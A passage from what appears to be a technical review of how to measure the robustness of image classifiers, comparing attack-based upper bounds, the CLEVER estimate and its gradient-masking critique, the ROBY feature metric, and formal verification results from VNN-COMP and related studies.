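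Bisection can locate the boundary more precisely. It starts with one point that has the original label and one that has a different label, then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half in which the label changes. For example, if the boundary is at 0.366 and the starting points are at 0 and 0.5, bisection first tests 0.25, where the label is unchanged, then 0.375, where it has changed. Ten tests shrink the interval by a factor of about a thousand, and they require only the network's labels.

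In more than one dimension, bisection finds where one line crosses the boundary, which is usually not the boundary point nearest the input. The linear classifier from the first section has its boundary at a distance of 0.5 from (1, 1). Bisection between (1, 1) and the misclassified point (0, 1) gives a distance of 0.83, because the line between them is not perpendicular to the boundary. HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only predicted labels, therefore alternates bisection with moves along the boundary towards the input.

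Other minimum-norm attacks treat the problem as an optimisation. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(g(x + δ), 0),

where the second term is a penalty for keeping the original label. If c is too small, the attack prefers a tiny perturbation that changes nothing, so it searches for a c that is just large enough.

Each of these methods gives an upper bound on d(x) if it ends at a misclassified point, because d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. A poor attack gives a looser bound, but the bound is still valid, so an evaluator can run several attacks and keep the smallest bound for each input.

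Attacks built for a fixed ε are poorly suited to estimating this distance because they can use all of ε even when a smaller perturbation would change the label. The size they return then mostly reflects ε. Siedel and colleagues found that every version of projected gradient descent in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a popular software package, kept going after the label had changed. They instead ran the attack one small step at a time and stopped it at the first misclassification.

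The step size limits the accuracy of the estimates. With large steps, they cluster at multiples of the step size, so Siedel and colleagues chose an ℓ∞ step of 0.0003, less than a tenth of 1/255. For the network with ordinary training, the decision boundary is about 17 of these steps from an average image. A larger step followed by bisection would probably give the same precision with less computation.

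They compared this method with other attacks from the same package on 20 images. In ℓ∞ it gave the smallest distances on average, although HopSkipJump did better on some images. In ℓ2 it was competitive with Carlini–Wagner, which took about 40 times as long, and in ℓ1 an attack designed for that norm was clearly better. The package's version of DeepFool did poorly, even though DeepFool is designed to find small distances. These comparisons show which attack gives the tightest bound, but not how close that bound is to d(x), because the exact distances were unknown.

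### Bounds from below

A lower bound requires a limit on how fast the score gap can fall. The local Lipschitz constant L is the steepest rate at which the gap changes anywhere in a ball of radius R around the input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the subject, equates such a constant with the largest gradient norm in the region. A perturbation of size s inside the ball can lower the gap by at most L·s, so it can't change the label while L·s is smaller than the gap. Hence

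d(x) ≥ min( g(x) / L, R ).

With several labels, the bound is the smallest of the values for the individual labels. It must be capped at R because the gap might fall faster outside the ball.

In the first example, with R = 0.5, the slope is steepest at t = 0.5, where it is 8. The lower bound is therefore 2/8 = 0.25, compared with a first-order estimate of 0.5 and a true distance of 0.366. But this bound depends on R.

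| Radius R | Steepest slope L | 2 / L | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 0.417 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 0.31 | 6.48 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 44 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The cap determines the bound when the ball is small, and a large ball contains steep slopes unrelated to the nearest part of the boundary. The evaluator therefore still has to choose a range, although every row of the table is a correct lower bound and a poor choice only makes the bound smaller than it could be.

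### Estimating the steepest slope

For a deep network, nobody can check the slope at every point of a ball. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate it from random samples. Their score is called CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For one input and one alternative label, they

1. draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient norm of the score gap at each and keep the largest,
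2. repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima,
3. fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the maxima and use the upper end as the estimate of L,
4. divide the score gap by this estimate and cap the result at R.

The third step relies on extreme value theory. If the largest of many independent draws has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Of these, the reverse Weibull suits quantities with an upper limit. Fitting it allows the estimate of L to exceed the steepest slope in the sample.

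The fitted distribution matched the maxima well for nearly all the images that Weng and colleagues tested. This is reassuring about the sampled slopes, but a steep region too small for any sample to hit would not affect the fit.

Weng and colleagues used R = 5 in all their experiments, which is far from the boundary in most of them. In n dimensions, a fraction 0.99ⁿ of a ball's volume lies within 99% of its radius. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 4 in 100 trillion. If the points are uniformly distributed, as the paper specifies, practically all 512,000 are almost exactly 5 from the image. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, an attack crossed the boundary at an average distance of about 0.2, so CLEVER measured slopes about 25 times farther away.

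The scores still followed the attack results to some extent. The table compares the average ℓ2 distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack with the average CLEVER score on 100 images per data set. Two of the networks have modifications meant to make them more robust: defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities, and a cap on the neurons' outputs.

| Network | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, CLEVER | MNIST, attack | MNIST, CLEVER |
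|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 1.113 | 0.819 |
| Convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 1.500 | 0.721 |
| Convolutional, distilled | 0.285 | 0.130 | 1.548 | 0.865 |
| Convolutional, capped outputs | 0.159 | 0.045 | 1.337 | 0.833 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER scores are consistent with the attack results. On CIFAR-10, the two rankings of the networks differ only in the order of the top two. On MNIST, however, the plain convolutional network ranks second by attack distance and last by CLEVER score.

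The average CLEVER scores are all below the attack distances, as lower bounds should be, but some scores for individual images are not. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score exceeded the attack distance for up to 25% of 100 images. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was at most 4%. Those scores are wrong, because the attack distance is a certain upper bound on d(x). The true error rates may be higher, since a score below the attack distance can still be above d(x).

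### Hidden gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a first layer to an ordinary, fragile network that rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. Rounding barely changes the images, so the network stays about as fragile as before. But tiny changes to a pixel usually leave its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients and gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

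A network with sudden jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very short, steep ramp. The constant is then finite but very large, so the correct lower bound is close to zero. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will almost certainly miss them.

The ramps would have to be extremely narrow, though, because a single value on a ramp is enough to reveal a huge slope. For a CIFAR-10 image, CLEVER draws 512,000 points with 3,072 values each, about 1.6 billion values in all, so the ramps could cover no more than roughly a billionth of the scale. The counterexample is still mathematically valid, but the version with plain rounding matters more for real systems.

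Rounding is one case of gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes as a network having gradients that are not useful for finding adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Masking also makes attacks that follow gradients overestimate the distance. Their estimates are still valid upper bounds, but a lower bound is false if it exceeds the true distance.

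Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is a tool for people who know how their network works. Someone who knows that the first layer rounds its input can ignore the rounding when calculating gradients, because the rounded image is almost the same as the original. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images using a 121-layer network, with either coarse rounding or JPEG compression added before the network. The CLEVER scores fell by 19% to 28%, depending on the transformation and the target label.

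The reply deals with the rounding layer, which Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the problem may be able to remove. He also worried that masking can arise unnoticed, for example when a neuron's output is so close to its maximum that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. Weng and colleagues partly answer this by using the network's raw outputs, which avoids the final step where such rounding is most common. But a user who gets a high score still can't tell whether the network is robust or the samples missed something, and Weng and colleagues still call the score an estimated lower bound.

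The same paper has a second version of CLEVER, which uses the gradient at the input and the largest curvature in the ball instead of the steepest slope. If b is the gradient's norm and a is the largest curvature, the bound is

( −b + √(b² + 2a·g(x)) ) / a.

In the worked example, b = 4, a = 8 and the gap is 2, which gives 0.366. This is the exact distance because the gap is exactly quadratic. The second version did less well on a real network, a 7-layer CIFAR-10 model. It raised the average score only for the easiest target label, from 0.024 to 0.026, while the attack distance was 0.101. It lowered the average for the other two kinds of target.

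### Both bounds on the same images

Siedel and colleagues tested both attacks and CLEVER on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using the two networks described above and a third trained with adversarial training. For each image they ran their stepwise attack and a second attack suited to the norm, and kept the smaller distance. They then computed CLEVER scores, using the largest attack distance of any image as the sampling radius R.

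| Network and norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Trained on altered images, ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Trained on altered images, ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

The attack distances and the CLEVER scores both rank the three networks in the expected order, but many of the CLEVER scores are wrong. In ℓ∞, more than half of the scores for the network trained on altered images are too high, and the mean score exceeds the mean attack distance.

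Siedel and colleagues suspect that the cause is this network's training, which taught it to ignore random noise. CLEVER searches for steep slopes at random points, and the network may be flat at nearly all of them but still have steep slopes in the few directions that an attack would find. If so, the score is least reliable for networks trained to withstand noise, and using it to compare them with ordinary networks would overstate the benefit of that training.

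Using more samples reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. For the ordinary network in ℓ2, 25 samples per label took 15 minutes and gave wrong scores for 37% of the images, while 512,000 took 18.5 hours and gave wrong scores for 15%. The computing time also grows with the number of labels, so a data set with a thousand labels would take far longer.

They suggest that sampling within each image's own attack distance might make CLEVER more precise. But this would make the last column of the table useless as a check. CLEVER scores can't exceed the sampling radius because, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains, the estimated constant might not apply to larger perturbations. If the radius is the attack distance, no score can exceed it, and the error rate would be zero however bad the estimates were. Siedel and colleagues recommend verification methods with guarantees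 for a reliable lower bound.

### A shortcut through the feature space

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, avoid both attacks and sampling. (The tool called ROBY in the section on robustness curves is a different one.) They look at a network's features, the list of numbers that it computes just before the final scores. For each class, they calculate the average feature list, called the centre, and the spread, which is the average distance of the class's images from that centre. Leaving aside some rescaling, the value for a pair of classes is

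ROBY = spread of class 1 + spread of class 2 − distance between the centres,

and the metric is the average over all pairs. Tight, well-separated classes give a low value, which Chen and colleagues interpret as high robustness.

For ten architectures trained on each of three data sets, the correlations between ROBY and the success rate of projected gradient descent were between 0.89 and 0.98. ROBY took about 0.2 seconds per network, compared with 16 to 31 seconds for the attack, so the claim that it needs about 1% of the time is accurate.

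On all three data sets, ROBY ranks the ten networks in exactly the same order as the attack does, which is almost too good to be true. For three of the CIFAR-10 networks, the ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 54.97%, 55.04% and 55.08% of the images. These rates differ by at most about ten images in 10,000, so a slightly different attack could change the order, yet ROBY's ranking still matches. Somebody else should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

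The results for adversarial training are less convincing. Chen and colleagues report that it lowers ROBY on all three data sets, but in their table the ROBY of MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.348 to 0.357. Many of the other changes are tiny. On MNIST, an adversarially trained LeNet has a ROBY of 0.49 and an ordinary MobileNetV2 has 0.29, which would make the ordinary network much more robust, but the attack fooled it on 66% of the images. Chen and colleagues give no attack results for the adversarially trained networks in this comparison, but adversarial training usually improves robustness on MNIST by a large amount, as it did in the experiments by Pu and colleagues described earlier.

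The first-order formula suggests why ROBY might miss this. The boundary distance is roughly the score gap divided by the gradient norm. ROBY uses distances between features, which are similar to the score gap, but it has nothing that corresponds to the gradient. Suppose two networks arrange their features in the same way, but one network's features move ten times as far when a pixel changes. Both networks get the same ROBY value, even though their boundary distances differ by about a factor of ten.

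ROBY also doesn't remove the need to choose a perturbation size. Chen and colleagues checked it against attack success at one size ε for each data set and norm, including the customary 0.3 on MNIST, so the two measures may not agree at other sizes.

### What an average distance hides

Most of these studies report the mean distance to the boundary, but a few very robust inputs can raise the mean enough to hide many fragile ones. The mean also depends on how the evaluator treats inputs that have no ordinary distance.

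Misclassified inputs are the most common case. Siedel and colleagues set their distance to zero, which counts them as failures, while Weng and colleagues leave them out. Suppose one network classifies 60% of the inputs correctly, all at a distance of 0.5. A second network matches it on those inputs and also classifies another 30% correctly, at a distance of 0.2. The second network is better. With errors counted as zero, its mean distance is 0.36 and the first network's is 0.30. With errors left out, its mean is 0.40 and the first network's is 0.50, so the second network looks worse because it gets more of the difficult inputs right.

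*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) measures how far misclassified images are from the decision boundary. This is useful for studying geometry, but including that distance in a robustness score would raise the score of a network that misclassifies images by a wide margin.

Another problem is that every attack may fail on some inputs, which leaves them without an estimated distance. This happened for 4% of the images on the adversarially trained network in the test by Siedel and colleagues, who assigned those images the largest distance found for any other image. The true distance could be larger, or a better attack could find a smaller one. The median distance wouldn't depend on the value assigned, as long as that value is at least as large as the median.

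Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track boundary distances during training, on samples of 1,000 images. For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance rose sharply after the first pass through the training data and then fell, even while the network was still becoming more accurate. It fell much less with adversarial training. The average was about the same for training and test images. Two versions of a network with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have different boundary distances because one trained for longer. DeepFool gives only upper bounds, so part of the fall could be due to the attack working better on the later versions. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the distances with other attacks or formal verification.

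They also plotted the distances of individual images. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distances varied less. Such plots are more informative than the error bars on the averages, which show standard errors. For 1,000 images, the standard error is about a thirtieth of the standard deviation, so an error bar can be narrow even when the distances vary widely between images.

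### Random noise and curved boundaries

Even an exact distance to the decision boundary describes only the direction in which the boundary is closest. If the boundary is flat, that distance is enough to calculate how often random noise changes the label, as in the linear example in the first section. If the boundary curves even slightly, the actual rate can be very different.

If an input has 3,072 coordinates and lies 0.5 from the decision boundary, noise with σ = 0.5 moves it about 0.5 in the direction of the nearest boundary point and about 27.7 in all the other directions combined. If the boundary has curvature κ in each of those other directions, it shifts by about κr²/2 at a sideways distance r. With κ = 0.001 and r = 27.7, the shift is about 0.001 × 768 / 2 = 0.38.

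| Shape of the boundary | Distance an attack would find | Distance noise has to cover | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves away from the input | 0.5 | 0.88 | about 4% |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 16% |
| Curves towards the input | 0.5 | 0.12 | about 41% |

A sphere with a radius of 1,000 has a curvature of 0.001, so all three boundaries look flat near the input. No attack that measures the worst-case distance could distinguish them, yet the third network fails ten times as often as the first in noise.

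Real boundaries may be less extreme. Mickisch and colleagues cite earlier work which found that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and curved in only a few. If only ten directions had a curvature of 0.001, the shift would be negligible, at about 0.001. This flatness would help explain why the linear formula worked fairly well for the networks that Ford and colleagues tested. An evaluator can check the formula for a given network by comparing the measured flip rate in noise with Φ(−d/σ), although a mismatch can also mean that the attack overestimated d.

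## Ranges established by formal verification

A verifier can prove that no perturbation within a given range changes a network's correct prediction, whereas CLEVER only estimates such a range and a successful attack only shows a distance at which the network fails. An evaluator can repeat the proof at different ranges to find the critical ε, the largest range at which the proof succeeds for a given input. A better verifier may be able to prove a larger range.

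### What a verifier proves

A verifier has to show that the correct label keeps the highest score everywhere in a ball around the input. It can't test every point, so it calculates limits on what each neuron can output. Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with one input number and two such neurons. Let t be the distance moved from the original input, and let the score gap between the correct label and the other label be

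g(t) = 1 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

The gap is 1 at the original input and shrinks equally in both directions, so the boundary is at a distance of 1. Suppose we want to prove robustness at ε = 0.8. The simplest method calculates an interval for each quantity in turn:

1. t lies between −0.8 and 0.8.
2. Each neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.8.
3. The gap is at least 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6.

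The method allows both neurons to reach 0.8 at once, although one is always zero when the other is positive. The resulting limit is negative, which proves nothing, so the method fails even though the network is robust. With this method, the critical ε is only 0.5.

Splitting the problem by the sign of t fixes this. If t is positive, the second neuron outputs zero and the gap is at least 0.2. If t is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and the gap is again at least 0.2. Together, the two cases prove robustness at 0.8, and the same split works for any range below 1.

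The interval method is an incomplete verifier, which may stop without an answer. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. In theory it always finds one, but the number of cases can double with every neuron that might switch on or off inside the ball, so in practice it may run out of time or memory. A larger ball usually lets more neurons switch, which makes the proof harder.

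Results from an annual competition for verifiers suggest how much splitting helps. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 3,373 tasks in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then an incomplete proof, proved 544 properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which also splits, proved 1,982. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because it entered fewer groups of tasks and the designers of some groups had removed cases that simple methods could prove. The two tools were much closer in the number of counterexamples they found, with 1,007 for SuperSimple and 1,182 for α,β-CROWN.

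### From yes or no to a critical ε

A single proof shows only that the network is robust within one range. To estimate the distance to the decision boundary, an evaluator can test several ranges, because a proof for one ball also covers every smaller ball, and a counterexample in one ball is also in every larger ball. If a verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the boundary distance lies between the two. The bisection described in the previous section finds such a pair quickly.

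In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) developed this into a way of evaluating whole networks. They object to choosing ε in advance for three reasons. It requires knowing what perturbation is acceptable, which may not be possible at that point. Robust accuracy at one ε doesn't show how much perturbation an individual input can withstand. Two networks can also have similar robust accuracy even if one barely withstands ε on most inputs and the other withstands much larger perturbations.

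They instead calculate the critical ε for many inputs and study the distribution, which is a robustness curve made from proofs rather than attacks. In the example above, they record 0.003, the largest range proved, so their distribution tends to understate robustness.

Binary search works less well when some queries never finish, so Bosman and colleagues run several queries at once. With two queries, they divide the remaining interval into three equal parts and test both dividing points. If they find a counterexample at the smaller perturbation, they stop the query at the larger one, because its answer must be the same. If they prove the network robust at the larger perturbation, they stop the query at the smaller one for the same reason. When one query finishes without settling the other, they start a new one in the remaining interval.

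The test used 12 fully connected networks for MNIST, all with ordinary training. Each network was tested on the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, which gave 2,301 network-image pairs. The search covered 200 values of ε in ℓ∞, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one hour per query. The table shows the average amount of computation per pair for the training images.

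| Queries run at once | Queries needed | Elapsed time | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 1.9 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 1.2 hours | 7.6 hours |

Running two queries at once needed the fewest queries, and running eight at once was fastest but used more than twice as much processor time. All versions found the same critical ε. If every query returned an answer, ordinary binary search would need at most 8 queries for 200 values. The actual average was higher because each time-out or memory failure leaves a value undecided, and the search then has to try others.

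For 61 of the 2,301 pairs (under 3%), at least one query failed between the largest proved range and the smallest range with a counterexample, so the interval was wider than it should have been. With so few pairs affected, these distributions are reliable for small MNIST networks. However, verifying one image on one network took about three and a half hours of processor time, while an attack can find an upper bound on the distance in seconds.

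### What the distributions showed

The results support the third objection. At a range of 0.012, which earlier verification papers often used, one network had a robust accuracy of 100% and another had 93%, but at 0.04 the first had 49% and the second 66%. These figures exclude images that the networks misclassified without any perturbation. The second network also had the highest median critical ε of the 12 networks.

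Bosman and colleagues also found that the critical ε was consistent with a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. That means that the logarithms of the values follow a normal distribution. If this holds, the median m and the spread s of the logarithms determine the share of inputs that a perturbation within ε can change:

share = Φ( ln(ε/m) / s ).

For a network with a median of 0.04 and a spread of 0.5, the formula gives a failure rate of about 8% at a range of 0.02 and 0.3% at 0.01. An evaluator could measure the critical ε for a modest number of images and use the formula to calculate robust accuracy at any range, even one too small for any image in the sample to fail.

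This last use is the most attractive but also the least certain. The expected number of failures among 100 images at a range of 0.01 is only 0.3, so the data can hardly show whether the formula is right there. The test that Bosman and colleagues used can reject a log-normal distribution but can't confirm one, and small samples make rejection less likely. The formula seems fine for the middle of the distribution, but an engineer who cares about the one input in a thousand that fails easily still has to look for it.

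The distributions of critical ε for training and test images did not differ significantly, so a network's overall robustness on one set of images is a reasonable guide to its robustness on another. However, an image's critical ε on one network is a weaker guide to its value on another network. On test images, the rank correlation between networks averaged 0.39 and fell as low as 0.13, where 1 would mean that both networks put the images in the same order. A range that suits an image on one network may therefore be much too large or too small for the same image on another.

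### The search has a range too

Calculating the critical ε still requires choosing an upper limit for the search. Bosman and colleagues chose 0.4 so that every image could be changed enough to cause a misclassification. This limit was probably high enough for their 12 ordinary networks. If a network withstood larger perturbations on some images, each of those images would be assigned a critical ε of 0.399, and the network's average would depend on the limit chosen.

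The ceiling is also higher than the range at which MNIST labels stay reliable, as the human study by Tramèr and colleagues showed. A network with a critical ε near the ceiling may keep the same prediction after changes that should alter it, and a ranking by critical ε would place the network higher for this.

The step size and the time limit also affect the result. With steps of 0.002, two images whose boundaries lie at 0.0031 and 0.0049 get the same value. With a shorter time limit, more queries would fail and some recorded values would fall, even though the network stayed the same. These effects are small for the 12 MNIST networks but not for networks that are harder to verify.

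The search also doesn't resolve Bosman and colleagues' first objection, that nobody may know what perturbation is acceptable. If an image has a critical ε of 0.04, someone still has to decide whether 0.04 is enough. The search is useful because they can make that decision once they have a measured value to consider.

### Where proofs become too expensive

Verification got much harder when Bosman and colleagues moved to adversarially trained networks, convolutional networks and larger images. The table shows some of their results for test images. A failed query is one between the largest proved range and the smallest range with a counterexample. An image is unsolved if no query gave an answer, and the gap is the average distance between those two ranges for the remaining images.

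| Data set and network | Training | Images with a failed query | Unsolved images | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Adversarial | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 78% | 0% | 0.016 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Ordinary | 44% | 30% | 0.008 |
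| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Adversarial | 30% | 62% | 0.023 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | Ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | Adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

The last gap is about 12/255, which is wider than the customary range for small colour images. An evaluator who knows only that the boundary lies in such an interval often can't tell whether the network withstands 8/255. Bosman and colleagues conclude that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They used graphics cards with 11 GB of memory and a limit of one hour per query, so newer hardware would probably narrow the gaps somewhat.

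The log-normal pattern mostly disappeared as well. Of the four adversarially trained, fully connected MNIST networks, three failed the log-normality test on both training and test images, and the fourth failed it on test images. The traffic-sign networks fit a log-normal distribution better after adversarial training, but so many of their queries failed that the shape of the distribution is uncertain. It would be unwise to assume that a new network's distribution is log-normal without measuring it.

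Verification is hardest when the perturbation range is close to the boundary distance, which is also where the results matter most. There, the verifier must handle many cases in which the score gap is nearly zero. A proof is often easy at much smaller ranges, and a counterexample is easy to find at much larger ones. Robust networks were also harder to verify in these experiments, so comparing good networks requires the most computation.

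Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that shows how this affects robust accuracy. Its designer trained six networks with a method that makes proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below counts images that timed out along with those proved robust, since any image that timed out might be robust.

| CIFAR-10 network | Range | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
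|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher proved accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust. At 8/255, the intervals are narrow, so most of the gap between ordinary and proved accuracy comes from real counterexamples. A low proved accuracy can therefore mean either a weak network or proofs that take too long to compute, and only the number of time-outs distinguishes the two.

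### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It was also the largest in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 18 VGG-16 tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, so the network's inclusion doesn't mean that tools can prove robustness to arbitrary small changes across a whole photograph.

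A network with many parameters can also be easier to verify than its size suggests if it has few inputs. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can split a two-dimensional square into small pieces much more easily than a ball in 3,072 dimensions, the number of inputs in a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 image. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the vision transformers for CIFAR-10 have fewer than 80,000. The designers made the transformers shallow and narrow because ordinary ones would be too hard to verify.

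The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks (94%) in the main track, but the designers chose the tasks with time limits in mind, normally six hours for a whole group. A search for the critical ε requires solving about a dozen such tasks for every image.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The competition's organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer for the winner and 94 for another well-placed tool. Rounding in computer arithmetic makes results less reliable near the boundary, where the score gap may be smaller than the rounding error. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the input limits, so one tool could prove that a range was safe and another could "refute" the proof with an input just outside that range. In 2026, the organisers required counterexamples to stay exactly within the range.

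### How verification benchmarks choose ε

Tools that can check a range don't explain where the range should come from. The benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 show several answers.

| Benchmark | Perturbations allowed |
|---|---|
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 1/255 in ℓ∞ |
| Traffic signs | A list of five ℓ∞ ranges: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 |
| Indoor photographs | Camera movement, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees |
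| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Changes of 5% to 40% to between 2 and 16 inputs |
| Electricity grid | A size at which a simple attack no longer finds a violation |
| Sentences | The smallest box around the embeddings of altered versions |

The designers chose several of these ranges to make the tasks suitably difficult. For the vision transformers, they removed images on which an attack succeeded or a basic proof worked. For the electricity grid, they adjusted the perturbation according to whether an attack easily found a violation. This is sensible for comparing verifiers, because a task that every tool can solve doesn't help distinguish between them. But it makes the share of proved tasks useless as a measure of a network's robustness, since the designers selected the tasks based on how the network responds.

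The camera benchmark defines its perturbation as a physical movement of the camera, which is realistic, but a hundredth of a millimetre is much less than a camera on a real robot moves.

The sentence benchmark takes its regions from the data. For each sentence, it uses altered versions that should keep the sentence's meaning and converts each one to a list of 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains all of these lists. This is a box-shaped version of the paraphrase region described in the section on class distances, and it has the same limits.

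### The same network with another random seed

A robustness proof applies to one trained network, and training is partly random. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. They stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, then tried to prove robustness for 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per proof.

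| ℓ∞ range | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The accuracy of the same networks varied by only 0.06 points. Le and Cao compared the standard deviation with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which were at most 9.85 points, and concluded that such improvements are unconvincing without confidence intervals. When they repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the range.

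Part of the effect comes from the choice of range. Le and Cao picked ranges over which the share proved robust falls from high to low, and on MNIST it falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in the range. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 in the range that the networks withstand, or about a seventh of 0.007. That difference is still real but sounds much less extreme. Measuring the critical ε instead of the share proved at a fixed range would probably have shown moderate variation between seeds.

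The comparison with other papers is also imperfect because Le and Cao used ordinary training, while the other papers develop networks specifically for certified robustness, and these may vary less between seeds. The five-minute limit could add variation, since a proof can fail either because a counterexample exists or because the network is hard to analyse. Even so, reporting results for several seeds, as Le and Cao advise, is a small burden compared with the risk of mistaking a lucky seed for a better method.

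Choosing the network that does best on a set of images works only sometimes. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every range. On the Mars images, it fell to 0.31 at one range, so the network that did best on one half often did not stand out on the other.

### Boxes of different shapes

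A ball allows every input value to change by the same amount, so its size depends on the nearest part of the decision boundary. If the network is very sensitive to one pixel, the critical ε is small even when large changes to all the others don't alter its classification. A more flexible region gives each input value its own lower and upper limit.

The linear classifier from the first section shows what this changes. Its score at the input (1, 1) is 2.5, with weights 3 and 4, so only decreases in the inputs can flip the label. The two inputs can fall by amounts a and b as long as

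3a + 4b < 2.5.

A uniform ball allows both inputs to change by just under 0.357 in either direction. But upward changes are harmless, so a box can extend upwards as far as the input scale allows. There are many choices for how far it extends downwards. For example, one box allows both inputs to fall by almost 0.357, while another allows the first to fall by almost 0.833 and the second not at all. Neither box can be extended further without including a counterexample, so an evaluator has to define "largest". If the criterion is the sum of the widths, the second box is larger, although it doesn't cover even a tiny decrease in the second input.

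Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, present a system called MaRVeL that searches for such boxes in neural networks. It works in a loop:

1. An optimiser proposes a box around the input.
2. A verifier checks the box and returns its weakest points, the inputs inside it where the score gap is smallest.
3. If the box is robust, the optimiser uses the gradients at these points to find directions in which the box can still grow.
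4. If it contains a counterexample, the system returns to the last robust box and restricts the limits that caused the problem.

On a data set with only two input values, where brute force can find the best box, MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the best average width. Earlier methods reached at most 26%, because they relied on incomplete proof methods that failed well before the boundary. On larger data sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, MaRVeL's boxes were on average 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods, but took 19.9 times as long to compute.

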